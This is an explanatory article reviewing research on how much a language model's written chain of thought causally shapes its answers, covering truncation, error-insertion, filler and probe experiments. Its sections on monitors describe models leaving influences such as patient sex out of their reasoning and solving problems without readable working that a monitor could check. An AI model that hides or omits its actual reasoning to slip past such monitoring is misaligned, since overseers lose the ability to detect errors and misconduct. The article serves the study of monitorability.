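# Does written reasoning matter more when an AI model's input is hard or ambiguous?

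## Written reasoning, difficulty and ambiguity

Written reasoning, which researchers usually call chain of thought, is the text an AI model generates before it gives an answer or takes an action. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write it before they reply, and some models that drive cars or move robot arms write it before they act. It is used mainly because it improves performance, as *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) notes, and because it is in words, a person or another model can read it too. A model can write a page of reasoning that has no effect on its answer, so it is risky to assume, as readers tend to, that the text shows how the model reached that answer.

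Written reasoning probably affects the answers to some questions more than others. A model asked which element has atomic number 86 can reply "radon" at once. If it first writes a paragraph about noble gases, you could delete the paragraph and still get radon. A person multiplying 4,827 by 6,394 on paper would write down four partial products and add them. A model that cannot keep the partial products in its internal states has to write them down too, and if someone changes a digit in one of them, the total should come out wrong.

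The causal role of written reasoning is how much the model's answer or action would change if someone edited or removed the reasoning. The hypothesis is that this role is small when the model can answer easily, and grows as the task gets harder or the evidence more ambiguous.

The multiplication example has some experimental backing. The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that researchers trained small models, with two to twelve layers, to multiply two four-digit numbers. With standard training, every model got less than 1% right. The task requires a model to retain earlier computations while it produces later digits, and these models never learned to do this. A companion article from the university, *Why can’t powerful LLMs learn multiplication?*, adds that one change to the training raised a two-layer model's accuracy to 99%, without any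 training on written-out steps. So whether a model can multiply without writing out the steps depends on the model and its training, not on multiplication itself.

Many questions are harder than naming element 86 but easier than a long calculation. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested models on questions that require combining facts they had already learned, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) When it had to answer immediately, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-fact questions and 34% of the three-fact questions right.

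### How earlier text becomes input

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it runs one pass through a fixed stack of layers, which turn the text so far into internal states and then into a choice of next token. The model adds that token to the text and runs another pass on the longer text. If it wrote down a partial product earlier in a multiplication, that number is therefore available to it in the same way as the original question.

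Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe a model's written reasoning as a form of working memory. Their argument is based on the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models. Within a pass, information moves up through the layers and across from earlier tokens to later ones. It can get from a late layer back to an early one only if the model writes a token and reads it in again. Any calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can fit must therefore go through the text at some point.

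*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives upper bounds on a model's opaque serial depth, the longest chain of consecutive elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, that it can perform between one readable point and the next. For a Transformer with L layers, internal states of D numbers and a text of T tokens, this depth grows at most in proportion to L × (log T + log D), so a longer text raises the bound only slightly. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the bound is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T operations. Doubling the text adds just 20 operations, and the bound at the maximum length is 11,662.

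A recurrent network, by contrast, passes its internal state directly from one token to the next. Its depth can grow in proportion to (L + T) × log D, so a long text allows a long calculation that nobody can read. The need to write is therefore a property of current architectures, and developers could design models without it. The Gemma figure of eleven thousand consecutive operations is only an upper limit. That limit is high, but it does not show how much silent calculation a trained model manages.

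All this shows that the written reasoning can influence the answer, and that some of it must when the calculation is long enough, but not that any particular sentence did. The model may ignore a sentence in its input, and its internal states may already determine the answer before it writes the first word of reasoning. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between needing to reason in writing and tending to do so. Developers train reasoning models to write at length, and these models often do so even on easy questions.

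Written text may also help a model even when its content contributes nothing. In a test reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve*, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 got 45% of fairly easy competition maths problems right with no written reasoning. When the tester put meaningless filler before the answer, such as a row of counting numbers, the score rose to 51%, presumably because the extra tokens let the model do more computation. Removing text can therefore lower a model's accuracy even if the words carried no reasoning, which is one reason researchers also alter the text instead of only deleting it.

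### From text to answer, and from computation to text

People who ask whether written reasoning is "real" may be asking whether the model's answer depends on what it wrote, or whether the text reports the model's internal computation. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, separate these questions and make claims only about the first. They call reasoning load-bearing where it constrains the answer and decorative where it does not.

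Decorative text can still be accurate. Suppose a model retrieves the fact that element 86 is radon and writes it down before answering. The text correctly describes what the model retrieved, even though deleting it wouldn't change the answer. Jia and Mu acknowledge that when a model in their experiments ignores a tampered step and still gets the right answer, its original text may have matched its internal computation.

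The more important case for safety is when a model needs written reasoning to answer a hard question, but that reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave models a difficult medical task with many possible diagnoses. They counted written reasoning as necessary only where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it, so the model could not have settled on the diagnosis first and justified it afterwards. Even so, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these correct responses, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

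A model can need its written reasoning to reach an answer and still leave out something that influenced that answer. In an example from Bürger and colleagues, a model may need several written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units. It can then take the patient's age into account within a single pass, without mentioning it in the text. Their percentages are minimums, which they estimated by comparing how often the model reached the diagnosis with and without the attribute. The method works on large numbers of responses and cannot identify which individual diagnoses the attribute affected.

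This limits what the hypothesis could establish even if it is true. A hard task may force a model to write out its intermediate results, but the model can still leave out other parts of its reasoning.

### Three meanings of "hard"

The hypothesis speaks of harder tasks and more ambiguous evidence, and in ordinary use "hard" covers both and more besides. Model-relative difficulty is how hard a task is for a given model, and researchers usually measure it by how often that model gets the task right. This requires questions with an answer key. Four standard collections, or benchmarks, supply most of them:

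- GSM8K consists of grade-school maths word problems that take several steps of arithmetic.
- MMLU consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school psychology to abstract algebra, and mostly tests recall. MMLU-Redux is a re-checked version with 5,700 questions.
- BIG-Bench Hard is a mixed set of reasoning tasks on which earlier language models did worse than the average person, among them multistep arithmetic, counting objects and identifying geometric shapes.
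- GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats MMLU-Redux as a test of easy recall and GPQA-Diamond as a test that needs several linked steps. But the accuracies that Jia and Mu measured on three small open models show that the four benchmarks can't be given one fixed ranking from easy to hard.

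| Benchmark | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 55.3% | 38.5% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 40.8% | 52.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.1% | 20.2% |

A claim that written reasoning matters more "on hard tasks" has to specify the model, because the relative difficulty of benchmarks varies between models. GSM8K is the easy benchmark for Gemma, but it is harder than MMLU for the DeepSeek model, although Jia and Mu say that their settings probably lowered the DeepSeek model's scores. For Llama, MMLU is about as hard as BIG-Bench Hard.

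Accuracy is a crude measure of difficulty in other ways too. A model might multiply four-digit numbers almost perfectly when it writes out its reasoning and almost never get them right when it doesn't. Its ordinary score would make the task look easy, even though the model depends on the written reasoning. For this reason, some researchers use no-reasoning accuracy, which is how often a model is right when it must answer without writing anything first. A low score can also have different causes. A model may fail because the question takes too many steps, or because it never learned some obscure date. The working-memory argument applies to the first cause. Writing at length won't supply the missing date, except perhaps by helping the model recall a related fact.

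An image, sound or scene is perceptually ambiguous when it supports more than one reading, either by its nature or because something has degraded it. The well-known drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit is ambiguous by nature. A dashcam frame with a dark upright shape at a foggy roadside is ambiguous because the fog has removed detail. A researcher can still mark a model's answer about the frame right or wrong, because the shape really is a pedestrian or a signpost, but can't do so for the drawing, which has no single correct reading.

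The working-memory argument gives little help with ambiguous scenes, because writing can't restore detail that fog has hidden. If written reasoning matters more for these scenes, there must be another reason. The text might break a tie. Once the model has written "probably a pedestrian", that phrase is part of the input to every later pass, and the image contains little to outweigh it. Alternatively, the model might settle on a reading when it first processes the image, and the text might then elaborate on it. The two explanations are equally plausible without a test, but only the first predicts that editing the text would change the model's answer.

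Informed people can share all the facts and still disagree on some questions, such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre or whether a particular joke counts as hateful. These questions have no agreed correct answer, so model-relative difficulty in the usual sense is not defined for them. Disagreement among people also doesn't imply that the model is uncertain, since it may return the same verdict every time.

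Multiplying 4,827 by 6,394 is hard for many models but not ambiguous, since every digit is legible and there is one right answer (30,863,838). Theories of why written reasoning helps deal mostly with tasks like this. For example, *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) analyses tasks in which a huge range of possible questions leads to a limited set of valid answers, as in mathematics, logic and programming. The analysis may not apply to tasks such as creative writing, which have many acceptable answers. The hypothesis that written reasoning matters more for ambiguous inputs therefore has much less theoretical support and depends more on experiments.

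### Monitors

A monitor is a person or a second model that reads written reasoning to detect errors or misconduct. If it flags something, the developer can block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), write that language models now commonly do this job, reviewing an AI agent's actions, its reasoning or both. Reading the reasoning seems to help, since *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to it outperformed monitors that saw only actions.

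If written reasoning has no causal role on easy tasks, a mistake in it may be a false alarm there, and a monitor can learn little from error-free text about what produced the answer. A model might need written reasoning to plan elaborate sabotage, but not to take a harmful action that needs no working out, such as deleting a file. As models improve, they can also do harder tasks without written reasoning. In tests that AISI published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). For the models AISI had tested before, the limit was about six minutes.

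## How the influence of written reasoning is measured

### Comparing answers with and without reasoning

The simplest test is to ask a model the same questions twice, once letting it reason in writing and once telling it to answer immediately, and compare the scores. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 1,218 such comparisons from 110 papers and ran their own with 14 models on 20 datasets. In the published results, written reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. The models in these comparisons reasoned because a prompt told them to, so the figures may not apply to later models that developers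 trained to reason at length.

Comparing a model's scores with and without written reasoning shows whether the reasoning helps on average, but can miss its effect on individual answers. If reasoning corrects ten answers and makes ten others wrong, the score stays the same although twenty answers changed. Writing also gives the model extra computation. Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would match that computation, for example by pooling the immediate answers to several prompts.

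*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which set out several of the tests below, counted how often reasoning changed a model's individual answers. On seven of eight multiple-choice tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) more often than those of a model with 175 billion. When models added 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, reasoning changed answers more often on the harder sums at a given model size. These results were early support for the idea that written reasoning matters more when a task is hard for the model.

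A model's answer may also stay the same with and without reasoning because the model is weak and picks option A whatever the question. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, corrected for this by dividing the share of unchanged answers by the share that stayed on the same letter when they shuffled the options. The corrected measure followed accuracy closely (R² = 0.74, so accuracy accounted for about three quarters of the variation). Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a model that gets nearly every question right both with and without reasoning, as on easy sums, will give mostly the same answers whether or not the reasoning influenced them. The measure therefore shows whether the model needed written reasoning to reach its answer, but not whether it used that reasoning.

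### Stopping the reasoning early

Forced answering can show where in the text the answer becomes fixed. Lanham and colleagues had their 175-billion-parameter model write 100 pieces of reasoning for each question, averaging four sentences each. They cut each piece off after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on. Each time, they made the model answer from the remaining text and recorded whether it chose the same option as it did after the full text. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

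When a question has only a few answer options, some early matches are lucky guesses. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) largely avoided this by using GSM8K, where the answers are numbers. A small open model, Qwen 2.5-3B, clearly built up its answer as it wrote. It got 1.5% of the problems right with no reasoning, 2% after its first step, 14% after the second, 27% after the third and 56% when it finished.

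A forced answer can also understate how far the model has got, because the prompt interrupts it at a point where it wouldn't have stopped. Boppana and colleagues suggest this may be why forced answers from their smaller models lagged behind what they could read from the models' internal states. The answer also usually appears near the end of the full reasoning, so a change at the last cut may only mean that the text given to the model now includes the answer.

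### Changing what the text says

Error insertion keeps the written reasoning but makes part of it wrong. Lanham and colleagues had a second model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake, then had the first model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. When the inserted sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 20% of 30%, got 6%, and chose the option 4.67% rather than the correct 7.2%.

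The table shows five of the eight tasks. The last two columns summarise how often the answer changed across all the places where the researchers cut or altered the text, with 0 meaning never.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Change from cutting | Change from an inserted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
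| MMLU (exam subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing texts) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Comparing scores with and without written reasoning can miss how much the reasoning influences answers. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by about one point, yet cutting or altering it changed the answers more than on any other task except AQuA.

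Jia and Mu make the model continue writing directly from the altered step. A model that is instead given the altered reasoning in a new message and asked for the answer can more easily start again from the question. Jia and Mu use only questions that the model originally got right, and sort the continuations into bypass, self-correction (the model points out the error and fixes it) and error propagation. Bypass and self-correction are hard to tell apart. When Jia and Mu had an AI judge re-sort the continuations that had not followed the error, the share it called bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on how they worded its instructions. Error propagation is the safer measure, as it depends mostly on whether the final answer is wrong. Two human raters agreed on it in all 500 cases they checked, though a model can also give a wrong answer for some other reason.

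Researchers can also replace all of the written reasoning. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs with Chain-of-Thought Are Non-Causal Reasoners*, gave models either a reference solution or reasoning with randomly changed numbers (on logic tasks, they negated some of the statements), and measured the average change in accuracy. In a second test, they kept the reasoning the same and changed the instruction, for example by adding a remark that favoured a wrong answer. They used the results to classify the answer as depending on the reasoning alone, the instruction alone, both or neither.

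When GPT-3.5 did addition, random numbers in the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, which was not statistically significant, while the misleading remark lowered it by 55 points. On GSM8K, the random numbers lowered accuracy by 72 points and the remark had no significant effect. Across 24 combinations of model and task, the most common pattern, with 10 cases, was that answers depended on both the reasoning and the remark. These classifications are coarse because any statistically significant effect counts as a cause. Altering the reasoning lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on LogiQA by only 4 points, but that counts the same as the 72-point drop on GSM8K.

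A model may treat random numbers differently from normal text, so coherent reasoning from another run is a better substitute. *Thought Branches* (2025) took reasoning that a model had written when the question came with a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and pasted increasingly long portions of it into the same question without the hint. Any remaining bias towards B must come through the pasted reasoning.

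*The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) adds controls to this kind of swap. It studies diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. Partway through a run, the experimenters replace the reasoning with text from another run on the same question, in which the model saw the opposite evidence. They compare this with four other replacements: reasoning from a run with the same evidence, which shows any effect of the swap itself; reasoning from a run with no evidence; the opposite reasoning with its words shuffled; and blank text. If only the intact opposite reasoning shifts the answer, the shift is due to the meaning of the reasoning and not merely the words in it.

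A different experiment swaps reasoning between unrelated problems during training. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained this way still answered 82% of familiar kinds of problem correctly, though they never wrote a valid solution. They evidently didn't need valid written reasoning for those answers, but the result doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

### Filler and paraphrase as controls

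Replacing written reasoning with filler text of equal length removes the content but keeps the extra tokens. Lanham and colleagues did this with a 2023 model, using rows of dots up to the length of the longest reasoning the model had written for each question. Accuracy did not rise, and on some tasks it fell slightly, so the extra computation alone could not explain why reasoning helped. Opus 4.5 did benefit from filler, so a study of a current model needs this control to measure how much of the gain depends on the words. A drop in accuracy with filler is harder to interpret, because a long row of dots is unlike most training text and may itself disrupt the model's answers.

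The other control is a paraphrase that keeps the meaning. Even a harmless edit might disturb a model, so if rewording changes the answer as often as an inserted error does, the error's content isn't responsible. Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the opening sentences of the reasoning without seeing the question, so that it couldn't add help with the answer. They left the end of the reasoning unchanged because it almost always states the answer. The original model then continued from the new wording, and its accuracy barely changed. They wanted to rule out that models encode useful information in their choice of words, but the result also suggests that rewording alone does little harm.

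*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) uses both kinds of edit. It uses one prompt to generate a rewrite that preserves every piece of information and stops before the final answer, and another to generate a plausible but wrong next step in the style of the previous steps.

A model's answers can also vary between runs without any edit. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), which tests whether a hint changes a model's answer, acknowledges that it did not match random draws between the runs with and without the hint, so a single changed answer could be due to chance. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) accounts for this variation by comparing how often the expected content appears in 100 responses per question with a hint inserted into the reasoning and 100 without.

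### Comparing internal states with the text

Activation probes require no editing. Boppana and colleagues trained probes to predict a model's eventual answer from its internal states at random points in its reasoning. Simple probes that used one token did little better than guessing, but probes that could combine information from all the tokens so far did much better. At each point, the researchers compared the probe with a forced answer and with a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the same text and was asked to identify the answer the model had settled on, or say "N/A" if the text didn't show one. If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, they treat the text in between as performative reasoning. They found much more of it on MMLU than on GPQA-Diamond.

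The size of that gap depends partly on the monitor, because one that replies "N/A" too readily makes the text look less informative than it is. A probe, in turn, can pick up information that the model isn't using. Jia and Mu trained probes that could predict fairly well whether a model would follow an inserted error, but when they pushed the model's internal states in the directions the probes had found, they mostly failed to change what it did. Because neither the probe nor the monitor alters the text, comparing them can show that an answer was available early, but not that the later text couldn't have changed it.

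### Why changed answers are not enough

Most of the editing tests count changed answers, and that count depends on how strongly the input already favoured one answer. Log-odds make this easier to see. The log-odds of an answer with probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 at even odds and positive when the answer is more likely than not.

In a made-up example, a model chooses between two answers, and a misleading text subtracts 1.5 from the log-odds of the answer that the input favours.

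| | Clear input | Ambiguous input |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds from the input alone | 4 | 0.3 |
| Probability | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Effect of the misleading text | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Log-odds with the text | 2.5 | −1.2 |
| Probability | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| Answer | stands | flips |

The text has the same weight in both cases, but it changes the answer only in the ambiguous one. If you only counted flips, you would wrongly conclude that the model relies on its text when the input is ambiguous and ignores it otherwise. You could get the same count even if the text had less weight in the ambiguous case, because cutting the answer's lead by 0.5 is enough to flip it there, while the clear case requires a cut of more than 4.

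So a researcher can't tell from flips alone whether a model gives written reasoning more weight under ambiguity. To find out, they have to pair the same text with clear and ambiguous inputs and check whether the log-odds shift further in the ambiguous case. The flips still matter in practice. If a bad sentence makes a car misread a foggy scene but not a clear one, it can endanger the passengers even if it had the same weight in both.

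Data from *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) support the illustration, though they don't come from written reasoning. The paper made small changes to French test inputs and checked which correct answers became wrong. In all six models, this happened most often when the two most likely answers had been closest in probability. The same effect may partly explain Lanham and colleagues' ranking of tasks. Without reasoning, the model answered only 28% of AQuA questions and 42% of LogiQA questions correctly, so it was probably often close to choosing another option. That is much less likely on ARC Easy, where it answered 96% correctly.

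For multiple-choice questions, researchers can calculate log-odds from the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. Lanham and colleagues and Boppana and colleagues both recorded these probabilities. Otherwise, researchers have to run the model many times and count its answers. Counting works badly for clear inputs. The drop from 0.98 to 0.92 is only six answers in a hundred, which is barely distinguishable from chance with 100 runs each, and if the model gives the same answer every time, the log-odds are not finite. The calculation also assumes that the effects of input and text add up on the log-odds scale, which may not be true of real models.

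Researchers studying how models give in to user pressure have run into similar problems. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports results for questions near the tipping point separately from results for all questions. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) criticizes flip rates because they don't distinguish cases where the reasoning goes wrong from cases where it reaches the right answer but the model gives a different one.

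### When the last line decides the answer

A model may also follow inserted text because of where the text states an answer. Solutions in GSM8K typically end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia corrupted the last third of these solutions and had Qwen 2.5-3B answer from them, accuracy fell by 76 points. With the answer line removed first, corrupting the same part lowered accuracy by only 4 points, which suggests that most of the original drop came from the answer line rather than the last steps of the reasoning.

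Garcia then varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The table shows how often two models gave the correct answer.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

When the last line was correct, it made almost no difference whether the reasoning was right. When the last line was wrong, correct reasoning gave only a little protection. Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong answer 59% of the time when the wrong line came at the end of the reasoning, and 2% of the time when Garcia moved that line to a header above the question. The 3B model was about as likely to follow a wrong last line whether or not it had written the reasoning itself.

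The 3B model's own answers built up step by step as it wrote. The steps can therefore matter while a model is writing but hardly matter once it has a finished text that ends in an answer. The effect also shrinks in larger models. Qwen 2.5-32B followed the wrong line only 1% of the time.

Garcia recommends first checking that the model can't answer from the question alone, then noting where the text states its answer, and corrupting the beginning, middle and end separately. Bao and colleagues' experiment lacks such a check, so part of the 72-point drop on GSM8K may come from random digits in the stated answer rather than in the working. This is less of a problem for Jia and Mu's results, because their models keep writing after the inserted error. Their models also followed early errors more often than late ones (33.5% against 22.5%), the opposite of what you would expect if they simply followed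 whatever was written last.

### When the model writes its way back

Letting the model keep writing after its reasoning is changed creates a different problem, because it can still reach the right answer. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, add three-digit numbers in writing, and changed a digit in one of the intermediate sums. They labelled 60 of the continuations by hand. In 44, the model pointed out the error and corrected it. In 8, it continued with the error but still gave the right total, and in 6, it added a strange extra step that led back to the right total. In the other 2, it carried the error through to a wrong total.

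Nearly all the final answers were unchanged, but in most cases the model got back to the right total by writing new steps, and those steps may have affected the answer. Recovery therefore doesn't show that the written reasoning had no effect. To find out, a researcher would have to stop the model from writing anything further, or alter the correction as well. A written correction doesn't prove that the reasoning affected the answer either. Kang and colleagues note that the model might already have had the right total internally and adjusted the text to fit.

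Kang and colleagues also found that the edit changes how the model uses its text. In a Transformer, attention determines how much each token draws on each earlier one. For one step of the addition, the model followed the altered number 21% of the time. When they forced it to use attention patterns recorded from other, unaltered sums, it followed the altered number 73% of the time. With patterns from other altered sums the figure was 15%, so the forcing alone didn't cause the increase. The model seems to detect the error and draw less on that part of the text. If so, error insertion underestimates how much the model relies on unaltered reasoning. The evidence so far comes mainly from a simple addition task, and Kang and colleagues leave open how far the finding extends to other kinds of reasoning.

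## Inserted errors as tasks get harder

Jia and Mu ran the most direct test of whether a model's answers to text questions depend more on its written reasoning when the questions are harder. They did this by inserting errors into the reasoning.

In one of Jia and Mu's examples, the model correctly solves a word problem in which a woman with 5 apples buys 3 more and has 8. Jia and Mu change this step of the solution so that she buys 7 and has 12, delete everything after it, and make the model continue from there. The model may continue with 8 apples as if nothing had changed, which is bypass. It may correct the number bought back to 3 and redo the sum, which is self-correction. Or it may continue with 12 apples and get the problem wrong, which is error propagation.

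The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Of 11,390 questions from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, Jia and Mu kept the 7,691 that Gemma answered correctly in at least three steps. In each solution, they altered a step that was a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. On GSM8K they changed a number or swapped an operator, such as plus for minus. On the other two benchmarks they inserted false statements of five kinds. In a solution about mitochondria, for instance, they replaced a step with a confident claim that the answer is the Golgi apparatus. This gave them 21,238 continuations to classify.

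### Results for Gemma

Gemma followed more of the inserted errors on the benchmarks where it was less accurate: 3.9% on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. Comparing MMLU with BIG-Bench Hard is fairer, because both had the same five kinds of false statement. Every kind misled Gemma more often on BIG-Bench Hard, by 13 to 24 percentage points. From MMLU to BIG-Bench Hard, the rate rose from 31.0% to 43.8% for confident assertions of a wrong answer and from 8.5% to 32.4% for contradictions of a fact.

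The BIG-Bench Hard figure is probably too high. Jia and Mu chose 60 of the human raters' 500 continuations at random. Among these, the raters found that Gemma had followed the error in 6 of 25 BIG-Bench Hard cases (24%), while the original labels gave 11 (44%). The software that extracted Gemma's answers had failed on tasks whose answers are words or option letters, usually by picking up a stray letter A. The raters counted 4 of 27 cases (15%) on MMLU and 0 of 8 on GSM8K. The three rates are still in the predicted order, but the samples are so small that the gap between 24% and 15% could easily be chance. The extraction errors may also have inflated the highest rates within BIG-Bench Hard, such as 96.8% on identifying geometric shapes and 87.1% on formal fallacies.

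Jia and Mu consider the comparison between MMLU subjects their cleanest evidence, because the answer format and the kinds of error stay the same. Gemma followed 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology, where it got 93% of questions right, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where it got 36% right. The highest rate was 53.7%, in global facts. The rate didn't always rise as accuracy fell. Gemma was more accurate in high-school macroeconomics than in clinical knowledge (82% against 75%), yet followed more errors there (23.4% against 18.4%). The two highest rates also come from only 90 and 54 continuations, and a single question can account for up to 15 of them.

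Global facts' place at the top fits poorly with the idea that written reasoning matters because it serves as working memory. The subject's questions are largely about world statistics, which a model has to recall rather than work out. Gemma may follow errors there because it recalls the right figure only weakly, so a confident false statement is enough to change its answer.

### Separating the type of error from difficulty

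GSM8K was the only benchmark with numerical errors, so its low rate might reflect weak errors rather than easy questions. To check, Jia and Mu also inserted false statements into GSM8K solutions, and numerical errors into multistep arithmetic, a BIG-Bench Hard task that is pure calculation. The table shows how often Gemma followed the errors in each case.

| Inserted error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
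|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of error misled Gemma more often on the harder task. The paper's headline figure of a sixteenfold rise for numerical errors is somewhat too high, because most of those errors in GSM8K were swapped operators. Gemma followed these only 2.6% of the time, which lowered the GSM8K rate to 3.9%. When Jia and Mu compare changes of the same size to a number, the rate rises about eightfold, from 8.6% on GSM8K to 64.5% on the harder task. For numbers off by one, it rises about elevenfold, from 6.1% to 68.1%.

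The multistep arithmetic results are the best evidence in the paper that Gemma uses its text as working memory. Gemma usually built on the altered numbers and usually ignored false statements. If it had merely been unsure of the answer and easy to sway, both kinds of error should have misled it about equally often. Two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks don't show this pattern. When evaluating true-or-false expressions and counting objects, Gemma followed numerical errors 18.9% and 16.2% of the time, respectively, slightly less often than it followed false statements. Jia and Mu think the model ignored the altered numbers because they were irrelevant to those tasks.

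They then combined 28,584 continuations in a logistic regression that used the type of error, the difficulty of the task and the interaction of the two to predict whether the model follows an error. The four levels of difficulty were GSM8K, MMLU, most of BIG-Bench Hard, and multistep arithmetic. Deviance measures how badly a regression's predictions fit the data, so a useful predictor lowers it. Type of error lowered deviance by 29, difficulty by 3,567 and the interaction by 14, which means difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the total reduction.

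That figure is difficulty's share of the improvement, not of all the variation in whether Gemma follows an error. Based on the error rates in the paper, the starting deviance was about 32,000, so the three predictors together removed only about 11% of it. Low percentages are common when the outcome is yes or no, but most of the variation is still unexplained.

The 98.8% also doesn't show that the type of error hardly matters, because the multistep arithmetic level of the regression contains only numerical errors, as Jia and Mu acknowledge. The regression therefore can't detect the 46-point difference between numerical errors and false statements on that task, and it attributes all of the high rate to difficulty. It's also not obvious that multistep arithmetic belongs at the top of the difficulty scale, since Gemma followed 18.6% of false statements there, less than half the BIG-Bench Hard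 average.

### Two other models

Jia and Mu repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, a small model trained to reason at length on the outputs of a much larger one. The table shows the share of errors that each model followed, with its accuracy in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
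| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Llama shows the same pattern. It is less accurate than Gemma and follows more errors on all three benchmarks, and it follows about 12% of numerical errors on GSM8K but about 78% on multistep arithmetic. The test with false statements failed on GSM8K because Llama wrote nothing after the inserted statement in 97.7% of cases, apparently because it treated the statement as its final answer. Jia and Mu left those results out of their main figures.

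Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though. Llama on GSM8K and Gemma on BIG-Bench Hard are about equally accurate (55.3% and 57.9%), yet Llama followed 12.4% of the errors and Gemma 40.9%. Even the lower human estimate for Gemma, 24%, is about twice Llama's rate.

DeepSeek followed few errors on any benchmark. It followed fewer on MMLU than on GSM8K, and it was also more accurate on MMLU, so its own scores fit the hypothesis. Jia and Mu instead say that its rates don't fall steadily as accuracy rises, but the result departs only from the order of benchmarks seen in the other two models. Both interpretations are uncertain, because published tests put DeepSeek's GSM8K accuracy at about 85%, while Jia and Mu measured 38.5%. They attribute the difference to always taking the model's most likely next token, whereas the published tests sample at random. If 85% is closer to the model's real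 ability, GSM8K is the easier benchmark for it and the result contradicts the hypothesis. Jia and Mu also kept only solutions with at least four steps, which left 1,603 continuations and removed many of the easier MMLU questions.

The low rates may come from DeepSeek's training, as Jia and Mu suggest, but they may also come from where the errors were inserted. DeepSeek first generates its reasoning at length in a marked-off block, then writes out a numbered solution. Jia and Mu put the errors in the numbered solution, after the model had probably reached its answer, so they were testing a summary more than the reasoning itself.

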